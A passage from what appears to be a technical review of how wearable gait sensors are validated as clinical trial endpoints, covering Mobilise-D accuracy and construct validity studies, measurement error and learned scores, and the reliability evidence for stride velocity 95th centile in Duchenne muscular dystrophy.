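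For foot contacts or freezing episodes, there is no natural count of non-events, so specificity has little meaning. Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

It is high only when both are high. Atrsaei and colleagues' median F1 score was 78.6%, a more sober figure than their 96.4% accuracy.

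### The Mobilise-D validation of walking speed

The 2024 study is one of the largest tests of a gait algorithm in daily life. Kirk and colleagues recruited 108 people in six groups: healthy older adults and patients with Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, COPD, heart failure or a hip fracture. Equipment problems reduced this to 97 in the laboratory and 82 outside it. Everyone wore the lower-back sensor and INDIP at the same time. The laboratory tasks began with straight walks at three speeds and ended with simulated daily activities. Participants then went about their normal lives unsupervised for up to 2.5 hours, with a list of suggested activities such as making a drink or climbing stairs.

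The two systems often disagreed about when a bout began and ended. For the main analysis, Kirk and colleagues kept only bouts that overlapped by more than 80%, which left 692 in the laboratory and 1,414 in daily life. The table gives the results for these matched bouts, with errors in m/s.

| Group | Laboratory: mean absolute error | Laboratory: ICC | Daily life: bias | Daily life: mean absolute error | Daily life: ICC |
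|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 0.08 | 0.86 | +0.04 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Heart failure | 0.12 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| COPD | 0.06 | 0.91 | +0.11 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.11 | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.11 | 0.79 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Hip fracture | 0.12 | 0.82 | +0.04 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.84 | +0.06 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

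An algorithm that is accurate in the laboratory may not be accurate in daily life. In the laboratory, the sensor was most accurate in the COPD group, but its error in that group doubled outside it. In daily life, the multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's groups had the same absolute error and nearly the same bias, but the ICC was higher in the Parkinson's group, where walking speeds varied more.

Speed estimates for single bouts have large uncertainty. In daily life, the limits of agreement for all groups combined were −0.23 to +0.35 m/s, so if the sensor shows 0.78 m/s for one walk, the true speed could plausibly be between 0.43 and 1.01 m/s.

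The matched bouts are also a favourable sample, since they make up only about 30% of those detected. A trial has no reference system to match bouts against and usually needs one number per patient. Kirk and colleagues therefore also compared each person's median speed across all detected bouts on the two systems. The mean absolute error in daily life rose only to 0.13 m/s, but the bias grew to +0.11 m/s and the ICC fell to 0.33. The ICC was slightly negative in multiple sclerosis.

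Kirk and colleagues attribute the low ICC to having one data point per person. This could explain the erratic results for single diseases, with 9 to 17 people in each group, but the confidence interval for all 82 participants runs from 0.12 to 0.51, so agreement was at best barely moderate. Part of the drop occurred because the ICC falls when values are less spread out, and people's medians were closer together than the speeds of single bouts. The rest came from measurement error, as the software overestimated the speed of slow walking and missed much of the walking, which raised the typical median from 0.57 to 0.68 m/s. A week of recording would make each person's median more stable but would not remove that error.

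*Connecting Digital Mobility Assessments to Clinical Outcomes*, a presentation to an FDA workshop (Rooks, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), gives the pass mark Mobilise-D set for itself as a relative error below 20% and an ICC above 0.7. Walking speed failed when every bout was counted but passed when only those longer than ten seconds were. Kirk and colleagues recommend the same ten-second minimum, but only one of their two analyses supports it. Among matched bouts, longer ones had smaller errors. When they analysed matched and unmatched bouts together, however, removing those under ten seconds widened the gap between the two systems' median speeds from 0.10 to 0.14 m/s.

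In 2026, Kirk and colleagues repeated the matched comparison with their rewritten software and the same dataset. The ICC was 0.81 overall, ranging from 0.53 in COPD to 0.93 in healthy adults. The bias changed from an overestimate of 0.06 m/s to an underestimate of 0.04 m/s. If a trial switched versions midway, investigators could mistake this shift for a change in the patients, which is one reason to revalidate after an update.

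### Why short bouts and impaired gait are harder to measure

Gait algorithms work best on steady, repetitive walking, such as a two-minute walk in which nearly every stride resembles the one before. A five-second walk from sofa to table is mostly starting, turning and stopping. Across the groups in the 2024 study, the mean absolute error in walking speed was 0.09 to 0.16 m/s for bouts under ten seconds and 0.06 to 0.11 m/s for bouts of one to two minutes. Short walks were also common, with about two thirds of all bouts lasting less than 30 seconds.

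Complicated movement has a similar effect. For all groups together, the error was 0.08 m/s in slow straight walking and 0.17 m/s in simulated daily activities. It rose from 0.07 to 0.12 m/s in healthy adults, but from 0.08 to 0.21 m/s in people with multiple sclerosis.

Slow walking also causes measurement errors. The software estimates stride length with a pendulum model, which fits a shuffling or lopsided gait poorly. Kirk and colleagues found that the sensor generally read too high below 0.6 m/s and too low at fast speeds. Patients with impaired gait tend to walk slowly and in short bouts, so more of their walking happens in the conditions where the algorithm is least accurate. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* (2025) describes bouts under ten seconds and speeds below 0.5 m/s as typical after a hip fracture.

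The 2024 study cannot separate the effect of disease from that of the software, because Mobilise-D used one set of algorithms for Parkinson's, multiple sclerosis and hip fracture and another for the remaining groups. It also did not test walking aids separately, although nearly half the hip-fracture patients in the daily-life analysis used one.

### Error that grows with disability

Suppose a patient's true walking speed falls from 1.00 to 0.80 m/s during a trial. The device reads 0.02 m/s too high at the first speed and 0.10 m/s too high at the second:

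measured fall = (1.00 + 0.02) − (0.80 + 0.10) = 1.02 − 0.90 = 0.12 m/s

Walking speed actually declined by 0.20 m/s, so the measurements missed 40% of the decline. A device that read 0.10 m/s too high both times would be less accurate on average but would measure the decline exactly.

Random error is less harmful than systematic error. If single bouts are typically off by 0.10 m/s in either direction, and the errors are independent, an average over 100 bouts is typically off by about 0.01 m/s. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) shows that purely random error leaves the estimated treatment effect correct on average but makes the trial more likely to miss a real effect. Adding patients or measurements can make up for that.

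By contrast, if a drug kept treated patients at 1.00 m/s while untreated patients slowed to 0.80 m/s, the device would show a benefit of 0.12 m/s instead of 0.20 m/s, and enrolling more people would not correct the error. Detecting the smaller difference would also take nearly three times as many patients, assuming the readings were equally scattered, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference: (0.20 ÷ 0.12)² ≈ 2.8.

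An error that differs between treatment groups is more dangerous because it can make a treatment look beneficial when it isn't. For example, a drug that loosened a stiff trunk might change the signal recorded at the lower back, and therefore the estimated stride length, without making anyone walk faster. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (2021) simulates errors that vary with time, treatment or both. In the worst case, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 0.6% of the time. The simulation concerned food questionnaires, so that percentage does not apply to gait measurements, but the same mechanism applies.

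In a 2012 study of patients with multiple sclerosis, the actibelt overestimated walking speed during a six-minute walk test by an average of 2 cm/s in the least disabled group and 26 cm/s in the most disabled. According to *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure*, the correlation between error and disability score was 0.68. All the patients were walking continuously, so short bouts cannot explain the pattern.

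Step counting had a similar weakness. In *Free-living and laboratory gait characteristics in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2018), an activity monitor's average step-count error was 27% in the more disabled group and 19% in the less disabled one. Errors varied so much within both groups that this difference is weak evidence by itself, but all five participants with average errors above 20% had the highest disability score in the study and walked slower than 0.6 m/s.

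Later algorithms have done better, more clearly for steps than for speed. Angelini and colleagues tested theirs on 93 people with multiple sclerosis, from those with no measurable disability to those who needed support to walk. During daily walking, the median F1 score for detecting foot landings was 94.4%, compared with 97.8% in healthy people. They counted a detection as correct if it fell within a half-second tolerance window, which is generous because a step takes about that long. But the median timing error was no more than 0.08 seconds, so most matches were much closer. Neither disability nor the use of a walking aid had a statistically significant effect on performance, which doesn't rule out an effect but is a marked improvement on the earlier monitor.

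Calculating speed also requires stride length, which Angelini and colleagues did not evaluate. Atrsaei and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate speed in 35 people with multiple sclerosis, with a bias close to zero and a precision of 0.15 m/s. A bias near zero is reassuring only if it holds for slow and fast walkers separately, since opposite errors cancel in the average. The problem that the 2012 study exposed is now smaller but still unsolved. In 2024, the Mobilise-D sensor still overestimated the speed of slow walkers, and Kirk and colleagues had too few patients to establish whether the error was linked to disease severity.

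A developer can at least measure the problem by plotting error against true speed and reporting it separately for each level of disability. A performance threshold for a trial should limit both the average error and how much the error varies between those levels.

If the pattern is stable, statisticians can also correct for it. Nab and colleagues propose measuring a separate group of people with both the device and an accurate reference, then using the relationship between the two measurements to adjust the trial's result. In the example above, the device measures only 60% of the true change (0.12 m/s instead of 0.20 m/s), so dividing the measured effect by 0.6 corrects it. The division enlarges the random error by the same factor, so the trial still needs the extra patients. The correction is also wrong if the people in the calibration group walk differently from those in the trial.

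## Construct validity: whether the number stands for what it is said to measure

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still not measure what it is meant to. Even if a sensor timed every walking bout at home without error, the average length of those bouts would be almost useless for judging how well someone walks after a hip fracture. Eckert, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *Construct validity of real-world digital mobility outcomes*, studied 405 patients at least 15 days after surgery. Average bout length had a correlation of −0.02 with distance in the six-minute walk test, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation for daily step count was 0.76.

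Walking bouts typically averaged 7.5 seconds. Even a frail patient can walk for that long, and many homes have little room for longer bouts. Eckert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which bouts became shorter when patients moved from hospital, with its long corridors, to their own homes. Average bout duration can therefore fall just as a patient recovers enough to leave hospital.

Construct validity is the evidence that a number reflects the property, or construct, its developer claims it measures. No instrument records walking ability or disease severity directly, so researchers have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

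### Four kinds of evidence

A measure has content validity if it covers the parts of the problem that matter to patients. For *Meaningful digital mobility outcomes for people with Parkinson's disease*, Lumsdon, Mc Ardle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 72 people, who most often described shuffling, slowness and poor balance. An expert panel then ranked the gait measures that best matched each symptom and put walking speed, stride length and turn duration first. Mobilise-D had not validated turn duration, but the panel added it because patients kept mentioning turns.

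Experts chose the gait measures for the symptoms that patients described in this study, and a measure that seems to match a symptom may fail to capture it in practice. Freezing was less common than shuffling but greatly troubled the people who had it. Average walking speed could miss freezing entirely, because a freeze of more than three seconds ends the walking bout and is left out of the calculation.

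Convergent validity means that a measure correlates with other measures of the same or a related property. In *Testing the construct validity of real-world digital mobility outcomes in multiple sclerosis*, Brittain, Long and colleagues (2026) compared a week of walking at home with a timed 25-foot walk in the clinic. Peak home speed, the 90th percentile of speed in walking bouts longer than 30 seconds, correlated at −0.73 with the time taken in the clinic. The correlations were similar in younger and older patients, which suggests that they did not arise only because both measures change with age.

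Even a perfect correlation does not show that a device measures the size of a change accurately. If a device overestimates walking speed by an amount that grows linearly as patients slow down, its readings can correlate perfectly with true speed and still understate every decline.

To show divergent validity, a measure should not correlate with unrelated things. Brittain and colleagues used systolic blood pressure and expected correlations below 0.2. All 24 measures passed, but a random number would also pass. One of them, the variation in cadence between walking bouts, was also unrelated to every measure of disability. A harder test would use something likely to contaminate the measure, such as the size of the patient's home.

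Known-groups validity means that a measure separates groups already known to differ. Brittain and colleagues divided their patients into three bands by EDSS score, and 23 of the 24 measures showed a significant trend across them. But the bands themselves depend on walking, since people in the mildest band could walk over 500 m unaided and people in the most severe needed a walking aid. In a large study, even a weak trend can be statistically significant. With 553 patients, a trend that explains only about 1.4% of the variation between people has an 80% chance of being significant. Average bout length also showed a significant trend, although none of the 11 experts who reviewed the results considered it valid.

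A difference between groups does not show which direction of change is better. *The future of clinical trials* (Yarnall, Alcock and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with Parkinson's disease walked at a higher cadence than healthy controls, probably because they take shorter steps. In multiple sclerosis, a higher cadence was associated with less disability. A trial that counted rising cadence as improvement could therefore be right in multiple sclerosis but wrong in Parkinson's disease.

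### The Mobilise-D clinical validation study

Mobilise-D collected these kinds of evidence in the two-year observational study of four conditions that it had presented to the EMA. Mikolaizak, Rochester and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in *Connecting real-world digital mobility assessment to clinical outcomes*, with visits every six months at 17 sites in ten countries. The consortium recruited just under 2,400 people, who wore a sensor on the lower back for a week after each visit. The construct validity results come from the first visit only, so they cannot show whether a measure tracks changes in a patient over time.

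The software produced 24 digital mobility outcomes per person. Two describe the amount of walking, seven its pattern (the number and length of walking bouts), six its pace, five its rhythm, and four how much gait varies from one bout to the next.

Before the analysis in *The Construct Validity of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes*, Megaritis, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote down the correlation they expected between each outcome and each clinical measure, based on a pilot study, earlier literature and expert opinion. This stops researchers from claiming afterwards that they expected whatever they found. For COPD, the team expected a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between daily steps and the six-minute walk, and 0.2 to 0.4 between daily steps and lung function. The results were 0.67 and 0.33. The first was above the expected range but still counted as a success because the rule accepted correlations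 up to 0.9, so a hypothesis could hardly fail unless the correlation was too low.

Mobilise-D summarized the results in the study's registry entry. The table lists the counts from that summary, each out of 24, next to the number of outcomes that other reports describe as having construct validity.

| Condition | People analysed | Convergent (registry) | Divergent (registry) | Known-groups (registry) | Construct validity (other reports) |
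|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 531 | 18 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Hip fracture | 505 | 17 | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| COPD | 549 | 17 | 24 | 22 | 17 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 556 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 19 |

The figures in the last column for hip fracture, COPD and multiple sclerosis come from the 2026 papers, in which panels of nine to eleven experts made the final decision. The figure for Parkinson's comes from a conference abstract by Sharrack, Brittain and colleagues, *Digital Mobility Outcomes are the Next Step in Advancing Neurological Care*, which also gives 21 for multiple sclerosis.

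### Why the counts disagree

The registry summary contains several errors. The heading over its known-groups column refers to outcomes "under" a correlation threshold, wording apparently copied from the divergent column. The papers on the other three conditions show that the column counts outcomes that differed significantly between groups. Taken literally, the heading would make the count of 23 for multiple sclerosis meaningless, when it is a favorable result. In the summary's description of the hip-fracture patients, some values are in the wrong columns, so patients appear to walk farther in the first weeks after surgery than months later.

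The convergent validity counts were also made using different rules. The figure of 22 for multiple sclerosis is the number of outcomes that reached the expected correlation with the EDSS, as a count from Brittain and colleagues' results confirms. Only 16 reached it for all four clinical measures, and the panel accepted 19 by adding three near misses. In hip fracture, only 10 outcomes met expectations on all seven comparisons, and the registry's figure of 17 matches the number the panel accepted. For COPD, the summary names a questionnaire about daily functioning as the comparator, but Megaritis and colleagues used six other measures.

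The 18 for Parkinson's is therefore hard to interpret. Both it and the abstract's 12 come from 531 patients, but nobody can tell which is the fairer figure without knowing how many comparisons an outcome had to pass. The differences in participant totals matter much less. The four cohorts in the table add up to 2,141 people, while a cross-disease analysis in *The Validation of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* (Frei, Long and colleagues, 2025) included 2,143. The papers used different versions of the database, which may explain the gap.

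In the hip fracture group, Eckert and colleagues found that two measures of walking speed had correlations of −0.21 and −0.22 with hearing loss, just over the 0.2 limit for divergent validity, so 22 measures passed rather than 24. Age probably explains this, since both hearing and walking decline with it.

The low known-groups count in Parkinson's may reflect the choice of groups more than the outcomes. The registry summary grouped patients by Hoehn and Yahr stage, which depends largely on balance and on whether symptoms affect one or both sides of the body. Even the six-minute walk test barely separated the first two stages, with average distances of 476 m and 447 m, compared with 366 m in the third. When Yarnall and colleagues compared patients with healthy controls instead, 20 of the 24 outcomes differed.

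### Which outcomes held up

The diseases cannot be ranked by these counts because the expectations differed between them. In hip fracture, the number of walking bouts longer than 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.59 with the six-minute walk, just short of the 0.6 threshold. In COPD, the same outcome passed with a correlation of 0.28 with lung function.

Frei and colleagues found that total walking time, step count, number of walking bouts, and speed and stride length in longer bouts did well in all four conditions. Outcomes from short bouts did worse. The multiple sclerosis panel accepted stride length in bouts of 10 to 30 seconds but warned that this measure probably reflects small rooms rather than the disease. The COPD panel rejected it.

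The results were also much weaker in the 100 hip-fracture patients who wore the sensor within two weeks of surgery, with only six outcomes correlating with clinical tests as expected. These patients walked about seven minutes a day, largely when the hospital's routine required it, and they were too similar to one another for strong correlations to appear. An outcome that is valid at home in the third month can therefore be nearly useless on the ward in the first week.

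In steady walking, stride duration in seconds is 120 divided by cadence in steps per minute, so the two measures should be equally valid. Yet the multiple sclerosis panel accepted cadence and rejected stride duration, both measured across all bouts. Average cadence was 88 steps per minute, which implies an average stride duration of at least 1.36 seconds, but the reported average was 1.27 seconds. The software must calculate the two on different bases, so the difference in validity may reflect the algorithm rather than the disease.

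Some of the panel's approvals are also generous. In COPD, it accepted three outcomes that describe variation between walking bouts, while noting that their clinical meaning was unclear. People with milder disease varied more, perhaps because they can adapt their walking to their surroundings or because they go to more places. If experts cannot say what an outcome measures, they have shown only that it is related to health. Megaritis and colleagues suggest treating this evidence as exploratory.

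### The puzzle of the comparator

All these correlations compare a home measure with an older one, usually a clinic test or a questionnaire. If daily walking speed agreed completely with the six-minute walk, there would be little reason to wear a sensor for a week, which is why Mobilise-D set the ceiling of 0.9. If the two disagree, the sensor may have captured something the clinic test misses, or it may be wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the correlation.

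The EMA accepted that daily performance had no gold standard when it advised Mobilise-D. Viceconti and colleagues report its view that the new measures "may or may not correlate" with capacity in the clinic or with patients' perception of their own mobility. This is fair, but it means that no correlation could refute the developer's claim to be measuring daily performance.

*A systematic review of real-world gait-related digital mobility outcomes in Parkinson’s disease* covers 27 reports and finds that gait measures taken at home separated patients from controls but had inconsistent links with the severity of motor symptoms. Clinicians' motor scores also include tremor, stiffness and finger movements, so a weak link between those scores and gait measures does not necessarily count for or against the sensor.

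The evidence needed for construct validity depends partly on what the measure is claimed to do. According to the Digital Medicine Society's (DiMe) summary of the regulatory position, a digital measure offered as a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for an established outcome, must correlate robustly with that outcome in each disease. Disagreement with the outcome therefore counts against a surrogate. If a measure is instead offered as an addition to the clinic test, its results must differ from the test's somewhere, and its developer should predict where.

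Viceconti and colleagues propose to show that digital outcomes monitor mobility performance better than clinic tests or questionnaires. But they define performance as mobility measured in the real world over a sufficiently long period, for example with wearable devices. This definition almost guarantees that an accurate sensor will do better than the other methods. It is still unclear whether performance is what patients most want a treatment to improve, and the EMA's discussion did not settle this.

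### Evidence that can separate better from wrong

Researchers can first rule out measurement error by fitting a reference system, such as pressure insoles and foot sensors, to the patients whose home and clinic results differ most. If someone walks briskly in the clinic but slowly at home, and the reference system also measures a slow speed at home, the difference is real. This check matters most for slow walkers, whose speed the Mobilise-D software tends to overestimate.

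In COPD, the correlation between walking speed at home and the six-minute walk was 0.36 in bouts of 10 to 30 seconds and 0.54 in longer ones, and 0.67 for peak speed in longer bouts. A valid measure should show this gradient, because breathlessness limits a long walk more than a few steps across a kitchen. But short bouts are also harder to measure, which would produce the same gradient. Location data could help separate the two explanations. Kirk (2026) used GPS to add context to walking in Parkinson's and found that most participants had three typical speeds, which were related to medication dose and motor severity. If agreement with the clinic is poor indoors and good outdoors at the same bout length, the surroundings are the more likely cause.

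Prediction gives a more independent test. Researchers can compare how well the home measure and the clinic test predict an event that neither defines, such as admission to a nursing home after a hip fracture. If adding the home measure to the clinic test improves the prediction, it contains information that the clinic test lacks. That information may still not be about walking. People in larger homes may take longer walks and also be able to pay for help that keeps them out of a nursing home.

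The strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial of a treatment already known to improve daily walking. If patients report getting around better and the home measure rises while the clinic test does not change, the home measure has detected something the clinic test missed. If patients improve and the home measure does not change, the home measure has probably failed.

EJS ACT-PD, a large Parkinson's trial, may provide part of the evidence for construct validity. Yarnall, Zeissler and colleagues describe it in *Towards digital mobility outcome measures in Parkinson's disease*. The trial plans to recruit 1,600 people at 43 sites and have them wear a sensor every six months. The researchers will test whether home measures correlate with the main trial outcomes and predict them. Prediction is the more valuable test, because correlation alone would not settle whether the measures stand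 for what they are said to measure. If none of the drugs works, the trial will not show whether the measures respond to a successful treatment.

### When a model imitates a clinician

For a learned score, the comparator is built into the measure. Developers often train a model on gait recordings labelled with clinicians' ratings, and then cite its agreement with those ratings as proof of validity. The argument has three premises:

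1. The clinician's rating measures severity.
2. The model's score agrees closely with the rating in patients it has not seen.
3. Anything that agrees closely with a measure of severity also measures severity.

The conclusion is that the score measures severity. Each premise can fail separately.

Ratings are noisy, which weakens the claim that they measure severity. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* points to large day-to-day fluctuations in symptoms, which an occasional clinic visit cannot capture. Noise also limits how well any score can agree with a rating. If the errors are independent,

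highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the rating)

where reliability is the correlation between two clinicians' independent ratings of the same patients. If it is 0.8, even a perfect measure of severity would correlate with one clinician's rating at only about 0.89. A model that reached 0.95 would not be better than perfect. It would have learned something about the ratings other than severity, such as the habits of a particular clinic.

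A model trained on thousands of clinical ratings can average out much of their random noise and may end up more consistent than any single clinician. Omissions shared by all clinicians are a bigger problem because averaging does not remove them. If a rating scale ignores how far patients walk at home, training a model to reproduce the scale does not reward it for using that information, even though the sensor records it. The week of real-world data is then used only to estimate the result of a short examination.

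A model trained on a rating can also learn a shortcut. Among Brittain and colleagues' patients, 98% of the most disabled group used a walking aid outdoors, compared with 17% of the least disabled. A model that only detected walking aids would separate the two groups well. Its agreement with the EDSS would be real, since the scale takes walking aids into account. But if a drug helped someone walk twice as far, and that person kept using the aid for safety, the model's score would not change. Models can use age or sex as similar shortcuts.

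This example also undermines the third premise. Agreement across many patients at one time shows that the score can rank people, but not that it will change when one person gets better or worse.

Finally, a model may rely on features without clinical meaning, such as the strength of the signal in a narrow band of frequencies. Patients can't be asked whether they care about such a feature, so the score lacks the evidence of content validity that walking speed can offer, though it could still be correct. The FDA objected that MC10's gait measures lacked a clear functional impact, and that objection would apply even more strongly to such a score.

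### When prediction is enough

Defenders of learned scores can reply that some uses do not require a known construct. A company that wants to enrol patients likely to decline within a year needs a score that identifies them. If the score does so reliably in new patients, it hardly matters whether it reflects stiffness, weakness or caution. Megaritis and colleagues take a similar view of simpler measures. Before discarding outcomes that failed tests of construct validity, they want to test whether those outcomes can predict clinical events.

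The reply is sound for selecting patients or estimating risk, because later events can show whether the score predicted correctly, but it does not extend to measuring a drug's effect, because the drug can change the relationship between the score and the outcome. For example, a drug that reduces trunk stiffness could lower a risk score based on trunk movement without preventing any falls. To use the score as an endpoint, the company would need evidence that changing the score also changes the outcome, which past correlations cannot provide.

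### What explanation methods can show

Developers often try to show what a score measures by using explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. One simple method scrambles a single input, such as cadence, and measures how much accuracy falls. Others highlight the seconds of a recording that most influenced the score.

These methods are good at exposing faults. They can show, for example, that a supposed severity score depends mainly on the moments when a walking stick touches the ground, or on a sensor's background noise. They can also suggest hypotheses. If a model relies mainly on turns, researchers have a reason to measure turn duration directly and test it as a separate outcome.

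An explanation of a model may correctly show that its score depends on stride length, but not whether stride length reflects Parkinson's, a painful hip or walking in a small flat. Explanations are also unreliable when inputs overlap. Cadence and stride duration carry nearly the same information, so a model can use either, and scrambling one may barely affect its performance because the other remains. A developer could then wrongly conclude that rhythm doesn't matter.

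A plausible explanation of a score can be risky, because clinicians may accept the score once they recognise a familiar feature in it. If stride length accounts for most of a score, the developer could instead report stride length in centimetres and check it against a reference. Otherwise, the part that stride length does not explain needs the same evidence as any other measure, which is a prediction made in advance and tested against events or treatment effects that were not used to train the model.

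## Reliability and meaningful change: the evidence for stride velocity in Duchenne

Drug trials compare measurements taken months apart, so a gait measure is useful only if it stays nearly the same while a patient is stable and changes when the patient gets better or worse. Correlations from a single visit can't show either property. The most fully documented attempt to establish both properties used SV95C, the speed that only the fastest 5% of a person's everyday strides exceed, in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

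### Stability, detectable change and change that matters

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements of people who have not changed. Researchers usually express it as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), here the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Responsiveness is a measure's ability to detect real improvement or decline. An adult's height is almost perfectly reliable but would not respond to any treatment for a muscle disease.

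The ICC has no unit, so it cannot tell a doctor how large a change to ignore. The standard error of measurement can, because it gives the typical error of one measurement in metres per second:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation between people × √(1 − ICC)

The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two measurements of the same person that chance alone would rarely produce:

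minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The √2 is there because both measurements contain error, and the 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%.

Suppose speeds in a group of boys have a standard deviation of 0.40 m/s and the ICC is 0.97. The standard error is 0.40 × √0.03, or about 0.07 m/s, and the minimal detectable change is about 0.19 m/s. A boy who measures 1.50 m/s in January and 1.38 m/s in June may not have slowed at all. Even with an ICC of 0.97, he would have to lose an eighth of his speed before anyone could be confident that he had slowed.

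The ICC also depends on how much the participants differ, so the standard error from one study is safer to apply to another.

None of this shows whether a change matters. The meaningful change threshold is the smallest change that makes a difference to patients, and researchers estimate it in two ways. An anchor-based method compares the measure with a separate judgement, such as a parent's report that a child is finding it harder to move around. A distribution-based method calculates the threshold from the measure's own spread or error. The second method is quick, but it can only show what the device can detect. A noisier sensor would produce a higher threshold, even if the same amount of change mattered to patients.

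### How long a patient has to wear the sensor

Longer recordings are more reliable because good and bad days average out. If the days vary independently,

ICC for k days = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + day-to-day variance ÷ k)

If differences between people account for 60% of the variance on a single day, the ICC is 0.60 for one day, 0.82 for three and 0.91 for seven.

In *Digital assessment of real-world walking in people with impaired mobility*, Buekers, Chernova and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 13,191 days of recording from Mobilise-D's four patient groups. They first worked out how many waking hours a day's recording must include to avoid distorted values, and then how many such days are needed for an ICC of 0.80. The order matters because a week of half-day recordings could give a step count that is very stable but far too low. The table shows the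 range across the four conditions for some of the 24 measures.

| Measure | Hours of wear per day | Days of wear |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | more than 13 to more than 14 | 2 to 4 |
| Speed in bouts of 10 to 30 seconds | more than 10 to more than 11 | 1 to 2 |
| Speed in bouts over 30 seconds | no minimum to more than 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Number of bouts over 60 seconds | more than 13 to more than 14 | 6 to more than 7 |

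Losing an afternoon of data lowers the step total but barely changes the average walking speed. Long walks are rare and depend on the day's plans, and even a full week of recording was too short to count them reliably in people with multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease.

The general rule from this work, more than 12 hours on at least three days, is a compromise. With three days, a third of the combinations of measure and disease still fall short of an ICC of 0.80, which is itself a modest target. With the standard deviation of 0.40 m/s from the example above, an ICC of 0.80 gives a minimal detectable change of about 0.50 m/s, which is good enough for ranking people but far too large for tracking change in one person. Since each person contributed only a single week, the analysis cannot show how well that week would agree with one a month later.

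The developers of SV95C asked for much longer recordings. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019) reports that in 28 patients the measure varied by 6.4% with 50 hours of recording and by 4.4% with 180 hours. Recording 180 hours takes two to three weeks, so the developers proposed 30-day wearing periods. Distance walked per hour still varied by 16% with 180 hours of recording, because it depends on the season and the family's way of life as well as the boy's muscles.

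### What missing data does

A strict rule on wear time reduces measurement error but makes the sample less representative. In the Mobilise-D data, people who wore the sensor less tended to have poorer function. Raising the daily minimum from 12 to 14 hours would have excluded up to 316 more participants, or 15%, and requiring five days instead of three would have excluded 211. Buekers and colleagues chose the looser rule because they judged that losing the sicker patients would do more harm than some extra error.

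Gaps in recording can also bias comparisons over time when they fall on particular days. Buekers and colleagues found no need for weekend recordings, but they tested only whether weekends made the measures less reliable, not whether people walked differently. In ten boys with Duchenne, SV95C differed between weekdays and weekends by 7% on average, or roughly 0.11 m/s at their usual speeds. If a boy wore the sensor mostly on school days at the start of a trial and mostly at weekends a year later, that difference would look like a change in his disease.

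The most damaging gaps in the data are those caused by the disease. A boy who loses the ability to walk has no strides to measure, and if the analysis leaves him out, the average for the remaining boys understates the decline. A trial therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for how to count him. Patients may also tire of wearing the device, though in the data behind the 2019 opinion, 31 of 39 still recorded more than 50 hours after six months. The developers also told the European Medicines Agency that they could not really verify that the patient was the one wearing the sensor. They relied on training and clear instructions to prevent anyone else from wearing it.

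### A speed from a mechanical model

The SV95C studies used Sysnav's ActiMyo device, which consists of two watch-like units, one worn on the ankle and the other on the wrist or second ankle. The units contain an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a barometer. The software finds the start and end of each stride using a mechanical model in which the lower leg rotates around the heel. It also reconstructs the ankle's path through space and uses that path to calculate stride length and speed. The device does not need to be calibrated for each boy.

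In a motion-capture room, the system detected 98.7% of the strides of eight healthy volunteers, and its velocity error at fast speeds was typically about 0.01 m/s. In 23 boys with Duchenne, the distance it calculated during 31 six-minute walk tests differed from the physiotherapist's figure by less than a metre on average, after a correction for the turns. The comparison in boys covered whole walks in a clinic, so the system's accuracy for their fastest strides at home is inferred from these two results.

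Stride velocity means the same thing whichever device records it. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023) therefore accepts any wearable device shown to be accurate and reliable. No agency could accept interchangeable devices for a learned score, such as a probability of disease, because the score does not exist apart from the model that produces it. SV95C is a strong precedent for measuring walking at home but a weak one for learned scores.

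The developers chose SV95C from five measures, including median stride velocity and distance per hour, mainly for its responsiveness. In boys over six who walked less than 450 m in the walk test, it fell by 8.5% in six months, compared with 4.7% for median stride velocity. Its correlation with the walk test in the first 45 patients was 0.54, the lowest of the four stride measures but higher than that of distance per hour.

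Choosing the most responsive of several measures tends to overstate its responsiveness, because chance contributes to every result. Later data suggest this happened with SV95C. The first 31 patients followed for six months lost 6.8% of their SV95C, while the median loss in a larger group was 0.067 m/s, or about 4% of a typical starting speed. The groups also differed in other ways, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

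### From secondary to primary endpoint

In 2019, the agency accepted SV95C as a secondary endpoint for patients aged five and over. It said that primary use would require more patients, longer follow-up, more data from healthy children and better support for the claim that a change of 0.1 m/s was clinically important.

That last request was justified. The developers had calculated the "minimal clinically important difference" of 0.0985 m/s from the measure's spread and its ICC of 0.937. This calculation gives the standard error of measurement, and it used no input from patients or parents.

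By 2023 the file covered 125 patients, the original 45 and another 80 from Europe, the United States and Australia.

| Evidence | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over two successive months | 52 | ICC 0.97 |
| Measurement error | 103 | Standard error 0.070 m/s, minimal detectable change 0.194 m/s |
| Comparison with 66 healthy children | 125 | Median 1.56 m/s against 2.71 m/s |
| Correlation with three clinic tests | 107 | 0.63 to 0.68, ignoring direction |
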